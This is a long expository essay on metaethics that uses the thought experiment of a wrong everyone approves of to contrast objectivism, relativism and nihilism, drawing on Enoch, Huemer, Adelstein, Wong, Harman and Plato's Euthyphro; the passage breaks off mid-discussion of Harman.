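# Moral objectivism, relativism and nihilism, and the test of a wrong that everyone approves

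## Three positions on moral obligation, and the case everyone approves

In metaethics, philosophers study whether moral claims such as "lying is wrong" can be true and, if so, what makes them true. Ethics in the ordinary sense deals with questions such as whether it is wrong to eat animals. Philosophers have given three broad answers to the metaethical question. Objectivists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Relativists hold that acts are wrong only by the standards of some person or group. Nihilists hold that nothing is morally wrong.

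A common way to contrast these answers is to imagine a wrong that everybody approves of. Suppose every human being approves of torturing infants for fun, and nobody feels any guilt afterwards. Is it still wrong? Authors use different acts (David Enoch, an objectivist, uses discrimination against women or men in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*), but the structure stays the same. We can call it the "universal-approval case".

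### Two questions, three positions

Nihilists hold that no moral claims are true. Relativists and objectivists both hold that some are, but they disagree about whether the truth of moral claims depends on what people think or feel about the matter. Relativists say that it does, while objectivists say that for at least some moral claims it does not.

Objectivism (many philosophers call it moral realism) therefore rests on the idea of a stance-independent truth, one that holds whatever anyone believes, feels or approves of. Richard Joyce illustrates this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* with a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1000. If we all came to think it was not carbon, we would all be wrong, but if we all came to think it was worth more, it would be worth more. Objectivists think the wrongness of torture is like the diamond's composition. In *Moral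 Stance-Independence*, Cuneo defines the idea more exactly. A fact is stance-independent if a full account of what it consists in mentions no stances (attitudes or similar activities), "whether actual or counterfactual". The quoted phrase matters because it covers attitudes people would have as well as those they do have.

Relativists agree that moral claims can be true, but they think such claims are incomplete until we specify whose standards apply. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, compares them to claims about food and speed limits. Nobody can settle whether a dish is delicious without knowing whose tastes are at issue, or whether a speed is illegal without knowing which legal system applies. Once that is specified, the claim is simply true or false. The relativist says the same of "polygamy is wrong", which may be true by one society's standards and false by another's. So relativists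 don't think that every act is permissible. If the standards belong to an individual, the view is called subjectivism. Relativists also disagree about whether the relevant standards are those of the person acting (agent relativism) or the person judging (appraiser relativism).

The main form of nihilism is the error theory. Error theorists think that people who call torture wrong are trying to state a truth and failing, because there is no such property as wrongness. Joyce compares this to how an atheist sees "God loves you", as a real assertion that nothing makes true. The comparison also clarifies what nihilists mean by calling an act "not wrong". An atheist who denies that God forbids theft does not believe that God permits it. Similarly, a nihilist who denies that torture is wrong also denies that it is permissible.

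### The case contains two tests

The word "still" in "Everyone approves of it; is it still wrong?" presupposes an answer to an earlier question, which is whether torturing infants for fun is wrong in the actual world, where almost everybody abhors it. Nihilists disagree with everyone else about that. The later question is counterfactual, since it concerns whether the torture would be wrong if everyone approved of it. It tests relativism, because if approval and disapproval settle what is wrong, then enough approval should make the torture no longer wrong.

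| Position | Is torturing infants for fun wrong? | Would it be wrong if everyone approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | Yes | Yes |
| Relativism | Yes, by our standards | No |
| Nihilism | No (and not permissible either) | No |

Relativists and nihilists give the same answer in the right-hand column, so someone who asks only the compound question and hears "no" cannot tell which view the respondent holds. A relativist thinks that torturing infants is truly wrong today but would stop being wrong if opinion changed, while a nihilist thinks that it was never wrong. An argument that works against the relativist may therefore fail against the nihilist.

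These are first-glance verdicts, and two rows need qualifying. Objectivism is the view that some moral claims are true and stance-independent, so an objectivist could in principle deny that torture is wrong. The "yes, yes" in the table is the answer of the usual objectivist, who thinks this act is wrong because of what it does to the infant. The relativist's "no" is correct only if the standards in force are those of the people in the imagined world. An appraiser relativist who goes on judging by the standards we have now may well answer yes.

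### What stays fixed and what changes

The case is supposed to change only whether people approve. The infant feels the same pain and suffers the same injuries as it would in our world, and the torturer still acts for amusement. If any of these details changed, for example if the infants felt nothing, we would be judging a different act. The people who approve must also know what they are approving of. If they approved because they believed that infants cannot suffer, they would be mistaken about infants, and their moral principles might be the same as ours.

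The words "for fun" similarly rule out the excuse that the act was necessary. The teaching handout *Ethical Relativism* discusses the killing of newborns among Inuit groups, which relativists have often cited as proof that moralities differ in their basic principles. According to the handout, these groups had so little food that an extra child could endanger everyone, and they killed newborns only under that pressure. Most readers would probably accept some principle that allows killing when many lives depend on it. If so, they share a principle with these Inuit groups and differ from them in circumstances.

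Why infants? An adult victim would presumably object, and then approval would not be universal. An infant has no view about the ethics of torture. (Strictly speaking, infants are human beings too and approve of nothing, so "everyone" has to mean everyone capable of an opinion.)

The case does not isolate approval perfectly, because approval has effects of its own. In a world where everyone approves, no parents grieve and no neighbours lie awake, so an objectivist who counts consequences has to admit that the act does somewhat less harm there than here. This hardly justifies the act, because the infant's agony was always the main harm and is just as bad there. But the case works only if "the same consequences" means the same consequences for the infant.

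Objectivists say that wrongness does not depend on minds, but they can still say that torture is wrong because it hurts, even though pain is a mental state. Their view requires only that wrongness be independent of opinions and attitudes *about the act*. As Joyce points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, hardly any serious theory on which some moral claims are true makes them independent of minds altogether. Utilitarians make obligation depend on happiness, and Kant made it depend on what a person can consistently will. The infant's suffering is not an opinion about torture, so objectivists can accept that wrongness depends on it to any degree.

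An earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the difference with two examples. Human choices are largely responsible for global warming, so the climate would have been different if our minds had been different, but nobody concludes that global warming is a matter of opinion. By contrast, if the relevant authorities decided that a gold nugget was worth twice as much, its price would double immediately, with no further chain of causes. The infant's suffering bears on the objectivist's verdict much as a fact about the climate would, because the infant would hurt just as much if everyone's opinion of the torture were reversed.

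Joyce reports the philosopher Elizabeth Tropman's attempt to define this. Roughly, the wrongness of an act is objective if it does not depend *only* on what some actual or hypothetical person believes about its being wrong, or on that person's attitude to it or to its being wrong. This definition rightly includes utilitarianism, but it also seems to include a theory on which an act is wrong when it both causes suffering and meets with people's disapproval. Wrongness on that theory does not depend only on attitudes, yet the theory implies that the torture would stop being wrong if everyone approved of it. Stance-independence in the sense given above is stricter and rules out this mixed theory.

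### What objectivists and relativists do not have to say

Objectivism claims less than people often think. It allows moral rules to have exceptions. Open Education Alberta's textbook chapter *Meta-Ethics* points out that someone can count honesty as a virtue and still think it right to mislead an SS officer about the Jews hiding in the attic. Moral truths can also be about particular cases. "It would be wrong to torture Laura's puppy after we go to the movies on Friday" is about one puppy and one evening, and it is as good a candidate for objective truth as any general rule.

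Objectivists also accept that circumstances matter. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house has a duty that the neighbours do not, and nobody thinks this makes morality relative in any interesting way. Kagan's chapter *Relativism* compares this to dietary advice. It is objectively correct that a person short of calcium should eat dairy products and that a lactose-intolerant person should avoid them. Relativism is a real rival to objectivism only if it holds that the *fundamental* moral principles vary, and not just the situations in which people apply them.

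Third, critics wrongly take objectivism to imply certainty about what is right. If moral facts do not depend on what we think, all of us could be wrong about them. The objectivist describes the universal-approval case as one in which the entire species has made a moral mistake. Belief in objective morality should, if anything, make people less sure that they are right, though it does not always have that effect.

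The remaining worry is that belief in objective morality makes people intolerant. Enoch replies that many reformers who fought bigotry, including Martin Luther King, seem to have drawn strength from the conviction that their vision of justice was objectively correct. Enoch adds that even if the belief did turn people into fanatics, this would give us a reason to keep quiet about it but no evidence that it was false. An objectivist can consistently hold that intolerance is wrong, whatever the intolerant think.

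Cultural differences do not by themselves establish moral relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes three claims. Descriptive relativism says that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality. Metaethical relativism says that the truth or justification of moral judgements is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. The normative claim says that we should tolerate people whose morals differ from ours. Anthropologists can gather evidence for descriptive relativism, but metaethical relativism follows from it only with another premise. The obvious candidate, that there is no objective fact where people disagree, is false, since people have disagreed about the shape of the Earth. The normative claim does not follow from metaethical relativism either, because if moral truth is relative to a society's standards, a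 society with intolerant standards has no duty to be tolerant.

The universal-approval case shows how different the first two claims are. Nobody in it disagrees about the torture, so there is no cultural difference to consider, but the metaethical claim can still be tested. Relativism does not depend on actual diversity. As Kagan notes, even if all actual societies accepted one moral code, the relativist would still have to say that they could have accepted another, and that other principles would then have been valid. The case describes one such possibility, in which everyone approves of the torture.

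### Views that fit the division badly

Some well-known theories do not fit neatly into a three-way scheme. Expressivists think that moral sentences express attitudes and do not describe facts. A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, thought that saying "Stealing money is wrong" is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of horror. An exclamation is neither true nor false, so Ayer agrees with the nihilists that no moral claims are true. But expressivists disapprove of torture as much as anyone and readily call it wrong. Some also call it *true* that torture is wrong. Sayre-McCord explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) that, on a minimalist account of truth, calling a claim true only asserts it again. Anyone willing to say that murdering innocent children for fun is wrong can therefore add "and that's true" without committing to anything more. Quasi-realists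 hope to use this approach to justify saying everything an objectivist says, including the counterfactual.

Constructivists complicate the classification in a different way. They hold that moral truths come from a point of view that we construct out of commitments we already have, such as the point of view of fully rational agents. The closely related theory that Roderick Firth published in 1952 makes moral facts depend on how an ideal observer would react, someone who knows all the non-moral facts and is disinterested and dispassionate. If every human being came to approve of torturing infants, an ideal observer who would have disapproved before would still disapprove, because the observer is not one of those people. The torture would therefore still be wrong on this theory, even though its wrongness depends on somebody's (hypothetical) attitudes. Firth called the theory objectivist, but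 Joyce classifies it as non-objectivist. Joyce is right on Cuneo's definition, which counts hypothetical stances along with real ones.

Divine command theory, which says that acts are wrong because God forbids them, also makes morality depend on a mind, but a real one rather than an imaginary one. The Open Education Alberta textbook groups it with relativism because on both views somebody's say-so makes things right or wrong. Yet under divine command theory the rules bind everyone everywhere, whatever humans think. People who accept it can therefore answer "yes, still wrong" as firmly as any objectivist, so that answer does not make someone an objectivist. The case varies only human approval, and morality might depend on another stance, such as God's.

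A more basic complaint about the division is that relativism and objectivism are not opposites. Joyce imagines someone who thinks that different duties apply to different castes simply because that is how the universe is. These duties are relative to a group but don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Joyce argues that the opposite of relativism is *absolutism*, the view that moral truth needs no relativizing, and that a theory can be absolutist without being objectivist, as Joyce classifies Firth's. Kagan and Sayre-McCord both add that relativism can count as a kind of moral realism, because a relativist believes that there are moral facts and that people can be wrong about them.

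This is a fair point about words, and it does limited damage. If relativism means that people's standards or attitudes fix what is morally true, then the caste theorist is not a relativist but an objectivist with repellent views about castes, and the three positions stay apart. The boundary with nihilism is less tidy. Some relativists, as Sayre-McCord describes them, agree with the nihilist that our moral claims as we now mean them are untrue, and offer relative ones as a replacement. They are nihilists about the morality we have and relativists about the one they would like us to adopt. (Labels vary too. The Alberta textbook gives the name "subjectivism" to the view that there are no ethical truths, which is close to the reverse of its usual meaning.)

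Others doubt that anyone can usefully define objectivism. Sayre-McCord objects to making independence from minds a requirement for realism in general, since no one could then be a realist about psychology. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster 2017) develops an anti-realist notion of objectivity, on which morality's objective features come from our attitudes and what matters is that they hold from every standpoint. The philosopher Gideon Rosen found that each attempted definition failed, and concluded that there is "nothing in the neighborhood to discuss". That seems too pessimistic here, because people can understand the question of whether the torture would be wrong if everyone approved, and can answer it differently, even if no definition of objectivity sorts every theory correctly.

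### Plato's version of the question

Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro* contains an ancestor of the universal-approval case, with gods in place of human beings. Socrates asks Euthyphro, a self-assured seer, what holiness is, and Euthyphro answers that the holy is what the gods love. But the gods quarrel, so Socrates concludes that the same things would be "both holy and unholy", in the Perseus translation. Disagreement creates this difficulty for any theory that rests on approval. The revised definition, that the holy is what *all* the gods love, removes the contradiction. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is "holy because it is beloved of the gods". Euthyphro comes to accept the first answer, which undermines the definition. If the gods love a thing because it is holy, their love cannot be what makes it holy, even if they all love it. Objectivists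 similarly say that we disapprove of torture because it is wrong, and that relativists have the order backwards. Socrates does not need to ask what would be holy if the gods changed their minds. Even if they could never have loved anything else, we would still need to know whether their love explains the holiness or the holiness explains their love.

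## Objectivism and the argument that the act would still be wrong

Socrates asked Euthyphro whether the gods approve of pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods approve of them. Objectivists today usually ask a more direct question, which is whether an act's wrongness would change if people's approval of it changed. They think it would not, and the case of a wrong that everyone approves gives them a short argument for this.

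1. If the wrongness of torturing infants for fun depended on whether people approve of it, then universal approval would make the torture permissible.
2. Universal approval would not make the torture permissible.
3. So the wrongness of torturing infants for fun does not depend on whether people approve of it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 states what "depends" means. If wrongness depends on disapproval as a diamond's price depends on what people think it is worth, the wrongness should disappear when the disapproval does. The premise also covers theories on which disapproval is only one of several things wrongness requires, because an act that lacks any of them isn't wrong. It does not cover theories about God or ideal observers.

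Premise 2 supplies the argument's moral claim, and objectivists don't derive it from anything deeper. They ask us to picture the infant, who is in exactly as much pain as before. It is hard to see how the onlookers' approval could make this all right.

Relativists have two ways out. They can reject premise 2 and accept that the torture would be permissible. Or they can reject premise 1, which means explaining how wrongness could depend on attitudes without varying along with them. (Some philosophers try to do this by tying the word "wrong" to the attitudes we actually have.)

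Nihilists can accept every line of the argument, because they think that nothing is permissible and that nothing is wrong, whether or not people approve of it. The argument therefore works against relativism, if it works at all. To reach objectivism, we also need the premise that torturing infants for fun is in fact wrong. Hardly anyone doubts that premise, so it is easy to add it without noticing.

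### Enoch's three tests

Asserting premise 2 without support invites the suspicion that we would say "still wrong" about anything we feel strongly about. Enoch responds by comparing morality with some subjects that are plainly about our tastes or conventions and some that are plainly about facts, to see which it resembles.

Enoch starts with a joke borrowed from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A child hates spinach and is glad to hate it. Asked why, the child says, "Because if I liked it, I would have eaten it; and it's yucky!" A woman who grew up in the twentieth-century West is similarly happy that she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would then have believed that the earth is at the centre of the universe, which is false. Her explanation has the same structure as the joke, but it is sensible and not funny. In the third case, a man is happy that he grew up in the United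 States in the late twentieth century, because in the eighteenth century he would have accepted slavery and racism, which are wrong. Enoch finds this about as unfunny as the astronomy version.

The child's mistake is to imagine liking spinach while still counting its yuckiness against it. The dislike was the only reason not to eat spinach, and in the imagined case it is gone. The earth's orbit doesn't depend on what the woman believes, so she can sensibly hold it fixed while she imagines believing something else. The joke is therefore meant to test whether a subject is all about us and our responses. If the joke works, the subject is about us in this way. Since the man's remark about slavery makes sense, Enoch groups morality with astronomy.

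Enoch cares about whether the answer makes sense. The laugh is just a symptom that it doesn't, so it matters little if the slavery version falls flat only because slavery is no laughing matter. A more serious difficulty is that the spinach joke, though good at separating mere tastes from everything else, may not separate objective facts from attitudes that are directed at the world. Suppose a mother says that she is glad she loves her son, because otherwise she would have neglected him. She holds her concern for him fixed while imagining that she lacks it, much as the child does with the dislike of spinach, but nobody laughs. The difference seems to be that the child's dislike is about a taste in the child's own mouth, while the mother's concern is about what happens to someone else. An objectivist will say that her remark makes sense because neglecting a child really is bad, and a relativist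 will say that it makes sense because of what she cares about.

Enoch's next test concerns what disagreement feels like. People who argue about whether bitter chocolate is better than milk chocolate are stating preferences, and perhaps trying to change each other's. People who argue about whether human actions influence global warming think they are trying to find a truth that doesn't depend on their opinions. Enoch asks readers to remember how it felt to take part in a serious moral argument, for example about abortion. To him it feels exactly like arguing about global warming, and he predicts that readers will find the same.

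One person can apply the test alone. Someone choosing a chocolate bar wonders what they like, but someone choosing between an ordinary car and a more expensive hybrid also has to wonder about the climate, which does not depend on them. Enoch thinks that when someone considering an abortion, or advising a friend who is, wonders whether it would be wrong, their position is much more like the car buyer's. This solitary version is the one that matters for the universal-approval case, where nobody disagrees. If one of the approving people began to wonder whether the torture is really all right, they would learn nothing new from an opinion poll, and the question would still be open.

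Still, "exactly like" is too strong. Most of us trust climatologists about the climate and aren't embarrassed to admit it, but we are much less willing to take a view on abortion from a moral expert. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce mentions this reluctance as something that appears to count against realism, and as a reason to doubt that common sense firmly supports objectivism. Objectivists can explain it in other ways, such as by pointing out that people don't agree on who the moral experts are. But moral disagreement seems to differ from both of Enoch's comparison cases, even if it is much closer to disagreement about global warming than about chocolate.

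The last of the three tests compares the universal-approval case with two others. Top hats are out of fashion, but they would not have been if we had all worn them and thought they were cool. Smoking causes cancer, and it still would have if we had been fine with it, never banned it and thought it harmless. Enoch assumes his readers think discrimination on grounds of sex is wrong, and he thinks it clearly would still have been wrong if we had all been in favour of it. The trouble with the imagined society, he thinks, is that its members have missed this. That is also why we would want such a society to change, and would fight for reform if we lived in it.

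We drop our verdict on top hats as soon as we imagine the fashion changing. This counts against a relativist who might suggest that we say "still wrong" out of habit, because we apply all our present verdicts to imagined worlds. People can let a verdict vary with attitudes when they think it depends on those attitudes. They don't do this with sex discrimination, and relativists need to explain the difference.

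Enoch leaves readers to work out how this last test relates to the spinach joke. In both, we imagine having different attitudes and check whether our actual verdict still holds. If slavery would still have been wrong had we accepted it, then accepting it would have been a mistake, and we can reasonably be glad to have avoided it. If spinach would not have been yucky to a child who liked it, the child has avoided nothing by disliking it, and the gladness is absurd. The joke should therefore be unfunny exactly when the verdict still holds. This makes the two results closer to one result reached in two ways than to independent pieces of evidence, so an explanation that undermines one will probably undermine the other.

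The examples differ in whose attitudes change. The spinach joke varies one child's tastes, so its moral version bears mainly on subjectivism. "Had we all been in favour of it" varies everyone's attitudes, so it also bears on relativism about societies. The remark about the eighteenth century falls between the two, because many people at that time, above all the enslaved, did not accept slavery.

Enoch then says what he means by "objective". He suggests that we care about the objectivity of morality because we want our reactions in these cases to be correct, so he looks for what would make them correct. His answer is stance-independence, which would explain why a verdict survives a change in our attitudes and why an argument about abortion feels as though only one side can be right. If your responses made abortion permissible "for you" and your friend's made it wrong "for her", you could both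 be right, and there would be little to argue about. Enoch compares people thinking about morality to scientists, who try to discover laws that hold independently of them, rather than to legislators, who make laws.

### Huemer's counterexample and his argument by elimination

The philosopher Michael Huemer used the same sort of case as an undergraduate. In a post on Econlib (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan reproduces part of Huemer's essay "Moral Objectivism", which Caplan had read in 1992. Huemer keeps the thing being judged the same, changes the people who judge it, and observes that its moral qualities stay the same. He gives the example of Nazism, which would not have been made right by everyone liking it.

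Relativists assert a generalisation. Huemer states one version of it in *Relativism and Tyranny*, another essay from 1992: what is right is identical with whatever the agent's society ordains. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that form, as a reader of Caplan's post pointed out. If there could be one act that everyone approved of but that was not right, then it is false that whatever everyone approves of is right. Objectivism requires only that *some* moral claims be stance-independent, so it could still be true if approval settled many other questions, such as which clothes are respectful at a funeral.

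Another reader complained that the example gets its force from our emotional response to Nazism, and suggested using free speech instead. The claim then becomes that free speech would not be right just because everyone liked it. The reader conceded that this is still true, which weakens the complaint, since revulsion can hardly explain our verdict about something we like. A third reader made the better objection that whoever runs the thought experiment still judges the imagined world by their current moral views. Expressivists and some relativists build on this point when they try to agree that the act would still be wrong.

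The counterexample is one step in Huemer's larger argument, which defends objectivism by eliminating the alternatives. He claims that anyone who denies objectivism (he calls all such people subjectivists) has to say that moral judgements are not claims, that they are always false, or that they are sometimes true but describe the person judging and not the thing judged. He rejects the first view because moral sentences behave like assertions, the second because virtually everyone can see that happiness is preferable to misery and that murder is impermissible, and the third because of cases like Nazism.

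Huemer's book on intuitionism uses the same strategy with more theories. Huemer recognises five, of which naturalism and intuitionism are realist, while subjectivism, non-cognitivism (roughly expressivism) and nihilism are anti-realist. He argues against all of them except intuitionism, and then defends intuitionism, the view that there are irreducible moral properties and that we know some truths about them by intuition.

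An argument by elimination needs a complete list of alternatives. In *Ethical Intuitionism*, a friendly review of Huemer's book, McNaughton (2006), also an intuitionist, questions whether Huemer's list is complete, since the book does not discuss modern Kantian constructivism. McNaughton suspects that Huemer would class it as subjectivism, which in the book already includes cultural relativism, ideal observer theory and divine command theory. That would complete the list, but it would also make subjectivism much harder to eliminate, because the universal-approval case is a counterexample only to cultural relativism.

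Huemer has an argument meant to address the whole category, and it is close to Socrates' question. *Ethical Intuitionism Part 1*, a critical post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes it. Suppose I approve of something. If I approve because it is admirable or desirable in some way, then that reason explains why it is good, and my approval does not. If I have no such reason, my approval is arbitrary, and it is unclear why arbitrary approval would make anything good.

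The post replies that this dilemma would rule out every source of goodness, including an objective one. Any source either has a reason for favouring what it favours, in which case that reason is what makes those things good, or favours them arbitrarily. Objectivists can answer that they aren't proposing a source in this sense. They think that the torture is wrong because of the infant's agony, and that there is no further authority whose reasons we could ask about. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why agony should make an act wrong, and someone who objects to arbitrary approval may find that just as arbitrary.

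### Adelstein's three options

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, has a version of the argument in which the list cannot be incomplete. In *Debate: Morality is Objective*, a 2025 post that started a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, he observes that a moral claim can fail to be stance-independently true in only three ways:

- it is neither true nor false;
- it is false;
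- it is true, but its truth depends on what someone thinks or feels.

Every moral claim either has no truth value, is false, is true because of someone's stance, or is true independently of anyone's stance. So anyone who rejects the first three options for even one moral claim is an objectivist. Adelstein thinks all three look mistaken for claims like "it is wrong to torture infants for fun."

He argues against the idea that this claim is neither true nor false by pointing to how we use moral sentences. Cheers and commands can't be used in the same ways. We can ask "is abortion wrong?", but "go Dodgers?" is not a question. We can reason that if torturing infants is wrong, then I shouldn't do it, and that since it is wrong, I shouldn't do it. If we put "shut the door" into that argument, the result is gibberish. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an earlier and longer piece by Adelstein, quotes more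 examples from Huemer. One is the question of whether it was wrong for the Emperor Nero to kill Agrippina, which is clearly not a request for instructions.

*Contra Bentham's Bulldog on Moral Realism*, a reply on the same forum, dismisses all this as a possible quirk of English. The Spanish word for "moon" is feminine, and nobody concludes from this that the moon is female. The analogy is weak, because we do constantly draw conclusions from moral claims, and they seem to follow.

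Caplan agrees with Huemer that moral claims can be true or false, but he gives a better reason for caution about the linguistic evidence. He notes on Econlib that people often phrase non-assertions as assertions for effect. "Dodgers rule!" has the grammar of a statement but means little more than "yay for the Dodgers!" Huemer answers that the linguistic tests reflect more than grammar. "I believe hurray for the Dodgers" sounds odd because belief is an attitude towards a proposition, which can be true or false. Caplan relies more on introspection. He argues that almost everyone thinks moral reasoning is supposed to be a search for moral truth, and that almost nobody will admit to treating it as a team sport. This is much the same evidence as Enoch gets from the feel of deliberation, and it is probably better than the linguistic evidence, although expressivists have their own account of both.

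Adelstein rejects nihilism because he thinks it is obvious that torture is wrong, more obvious than the premises of any argument for nihilism. Against the view that torture is wrong only because of somebody's attitudes, he imagines a society that agrees unanimously that all babies should be tortured to death, and argues that the torture would still be wrong. He also gives an example that involves no moral attitudes. Dinosaurs tore out each other's throats long before anyone had a moral belief, and it seems that the victims' agony was bad even then.

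The dinosaur case is a useful variation because it removes disapproval without adding approval. It proves a little less than the infant case, though. A Tyrannosaurus does nothing wrong, so the example is about badness rather than wrongness. The victims also had an attitude of a kind, since they presumably hated what was happening to them, but that is not an opinion about whether pain is bad.

Adelstein's list solves McNaughton's problem, since it places constructivism under stance-dependent truth. But that option then includes every theory that bases morality on anyone's attitudes, real or hypothetical, and our reaction to the unanimous society counts only against theories that use the actual attitudes of the people in it. The claim that torture is wrong because fully rational agents would reject it may well be mistaken, but it doesn't look absurd in the way that "torture is fine if everyone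 likes it" does. An objectivist needs a further argument to rule it out, such as Huemer's about reasons and arbitrariness.

A commenter on the *Contra* post, who is an anti-realist, gives a fair account of what Adelstein's argument is for. It is meant to get readers to discover their own commitments. They try each of the three options on a moral claim that they accept, find that none of them fits, and realise that they were objectivists all along. (The commenter does not share Adelstein's intuitions, and asks whom the view is supposed to be intuitive to.)

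### Religious belief passes the same tests

Enoch does not claim much more than this for his own tests, and he explains their limit by comparing morality with religion. A devout Catholic may be glad of her Catholic upbringing, even though she knows that a different one would have left her with different beliefs. When she argues with a Protestant about doctrine, it feels like an argument about how things are. She thinks the doctrines would still be true if she lost her faith. For many religious people, then, religious belief seems to pass all three tests. It follows that if the Catholic's beliefs are true, her church's doctrines must hold whatever anyone thinks of them. But as Enoch, an atheist, points out, it doesn't follow that atheism is false, let alone that Catholicism is true.

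He likewise concludes that moral discourse "aspires to objectivity". For our moral judgements to be true, people must have rights and duties, and some ways of living must be better than others, whatever anybody thinks. Whether there are any such truths is "quite another" question, which the tests do not settle.

Enoch gives two reasons why this limited result matters. First, we can't check whether morality's commitments are met until we know what they are, just as we can't judge Catholicism without finding out what Catholics believe. Second, we learn something about ourselves. If moral claims can be true only if they are objectively true, and you believe at least one of them, such as that torturing infants is wrong, then you are already committed to there being an objective moral truth, even if you call yourself a relativist. Enoch jokes about this in the title of his essay on why he is an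 objectivist, which adds "And Why You Are, Too".

This step works against people who say that all morality is relative but also say that slavery was wrong, without meaning "by our standards". It shows that they have to give something up, but not that it should be the relativism. Enoch allows that a strong enough argument could force us to abandon our objectivist starting point, but he thinks objectivism is "the view to beat" until someone produces one. He also acknowledges that many philosophers who reject the straightforward objectivist picture still hope to pass his three tests without moral facts that are independent of our responses.

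Nihilists can refuse the step. Enoch needs his readers to hold at least one moral belief, so he asks, "don't you think that some things are wrong?" Nihilists answer no. They can agree with everything Enoch says about moral belief and remain nihilists, just as an atheist can agree with everything he says about the Catholic and remain an atheist, because people don't take on the commitments of a belief they don't hold.

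Enoch's tests, if they work, make trouble for relativists but help nihilists about as much as they help objectivists. As Joyce explains in the encyclopedia entry, the traditional argument for the error theory first establishes that moral claims commit us to something, such as objective values, and then argues that nothing of the kind exists. J. L. Mackie, who named the error theory in 1977, agreed with objectivists about what moral claims mean but denied that objective values exist. Enoch's tests would support the first half of Mackie's case.

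It is hard to have no moral beliefs. Someone who accepts nihilism may still think, on reading about a torturer, that this person did something terribly wrong, and Enoch can then point out that the two beliefs are inconsistent. But the reader could resolve the inconsistency by giving up the belief that the torturer did wrong instead of giving up nihilism. To rule out that response, objectivists have to argue that we are more certain that torture is wrong than we could be of anything a nihilist might say against it.

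## Relativism and the question of whose standards count

Relativists believe, as Enoch does, that the torturer does wrong, so they don't need the nihilist's reply. Most of them came to relativism by thinking about questions that divide reasonable people, not about the torture of infants, which nearly everybody agrees is wrong.

### Disagreement that nobody can settle

The philosopher David Wong grew up in a Chinese American family in the Midwest. His mother once told him that she didn't understand the American obsession with happiness, and that what mattered most was to fulfil one's responsibilities, above all to family. He partly agreed with her, but he also wanted to be free to pursue happiness. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) treats this as a conflict between a morality centred on relationships and community and one centred on individual rights. He also describes a scene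 from the film *A Great Wall*, in which a Chinese girl learns about privacy from her American cousin and then objects to her mother's opening her mail. The mother doesn't understand why she should need permission to find out what is going on in her daughter's life.

Wong does not think disagreement proves anything by itself, since people may lack evidence or believe what flatters them, as successful people do when they remember their struggles and forget who helped. But he doubts that such errors explain all moral disagreement. In conflicts like his own, both sides often recognise the same values but rank them differently, and he sees little reason to expect further inquiry to produce a single correct ranking. He explains this by arguing that moralities grow out of human cultures because people need to cooperate and to keep their own motives in some order. Human nature limits which moralities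 can meet these needs, but more than one can. Wong therefore concludes that there is a "bounded plurality" of true moralities.

These limits affect what Wong can say about the universal-approval case. According to a review of his 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wong thinks an adequate morality has to foster family relationships, because people become capable agents only through the care they receive early in life. A code that approved of torturing infants for fun would probably fail this requirement, even if everyone accepted it. Wong can therefore be a relativist about privacy and still say the torture would be wrong. It is less clear whether he can say so for the right reason. If a society tortured only a few infants and raised the rest lovingly, its morality might work well for nearly everyone else, and Wong would have to base his objection on what it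 did to those few.

The reviewer's main challenge to Wong is that an objectivist can accept most of his evidence, because a single set of general principles might require different things in different circumstances, or might permit either of two choices. Wong answers that the general limits do not determine which values take priority, so groups have to decide this for themselves.

In *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, Björnsson and Francén Olinder describe how Enoch responds to objections to realism, including the one from disagreement, in his book *Taking Morality Seriously*. He separates each objection into several versions and argues that every version misses its target, fails, or makes realism only slightly less plausible. He also says the argument from disagreement defeats itself. The relativist reasons that if people cannot rationally settle a moral dispute, there is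 no objective truth about it. But philosophers have not settled their dispute about relativism either, so by the same reasoning there is no objective truth about whether relativism is correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to this charge. Relativists can accept the result and say that relativism is true in some frameworks and not in others, which leaves objectivists free to ignore it. Or they can argue that reasoning can settle the dispute about relativism but not the moral disputes. The second reply is better, but the relativist still has to show that the two kinds of dispute differ. Wong's argument is less exposed to the charge because he does not assume that every unsettled dispute lacks an objective answer. He offers relativism as the best explanation of certain moral conflicts, and an explanation can be the best one even if people still dispute it.

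### Obligation and the agent's own motives

Gilbert Harman's case for relativism relies less on hard moral questions. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), he begins by asking when a moral demand applies to someone. A law applies to everyone in its territory, including people who have no reason to obey it. But Harman thinks a moral demand applies to you only if you have a compelling reason to follow it, which means you could reach a decision to follow it if you knew the facts and reasoned well.

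1. A moral demand applies to a person only if that person accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance of the facts, a failure to think things through, or a defect such as irrationality.
2. Some people reject a demand that applies to others, without any such failing, and no deeper demand that both groups could rationally accept explains the difference.
3. So different people are subject to different fundamental moral demands.

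Harman supports the second premise with the example of professional criminals who will kill if there is something to gain. He supposes that some of them know all the relevant facts and reason perfectly well. If so, the demand not to kill does not apply to them. The same would be true of the people in the universal-approval case, provided that their approval doesn't depend on a mistake or a defect of reasoning. (Sharon Street, another philosopher who bases reasons on an agent's own attitudes, accepts a similar result about an imagined Caligula.)

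Critics usually attack the first premise. The philosopher William Frankena distinguished reasons that *justify* an act from reasons that could *motivate* the agent to do it. On this view, a killer may have many justifying reasons not to kill but no motivating ones. Harman finds the distinction ad hoc. The explanation is circular if a justifying reason is a reason to think that one ought to do something, and thinking that one ought to do it is thinking that one has reasons to do it.

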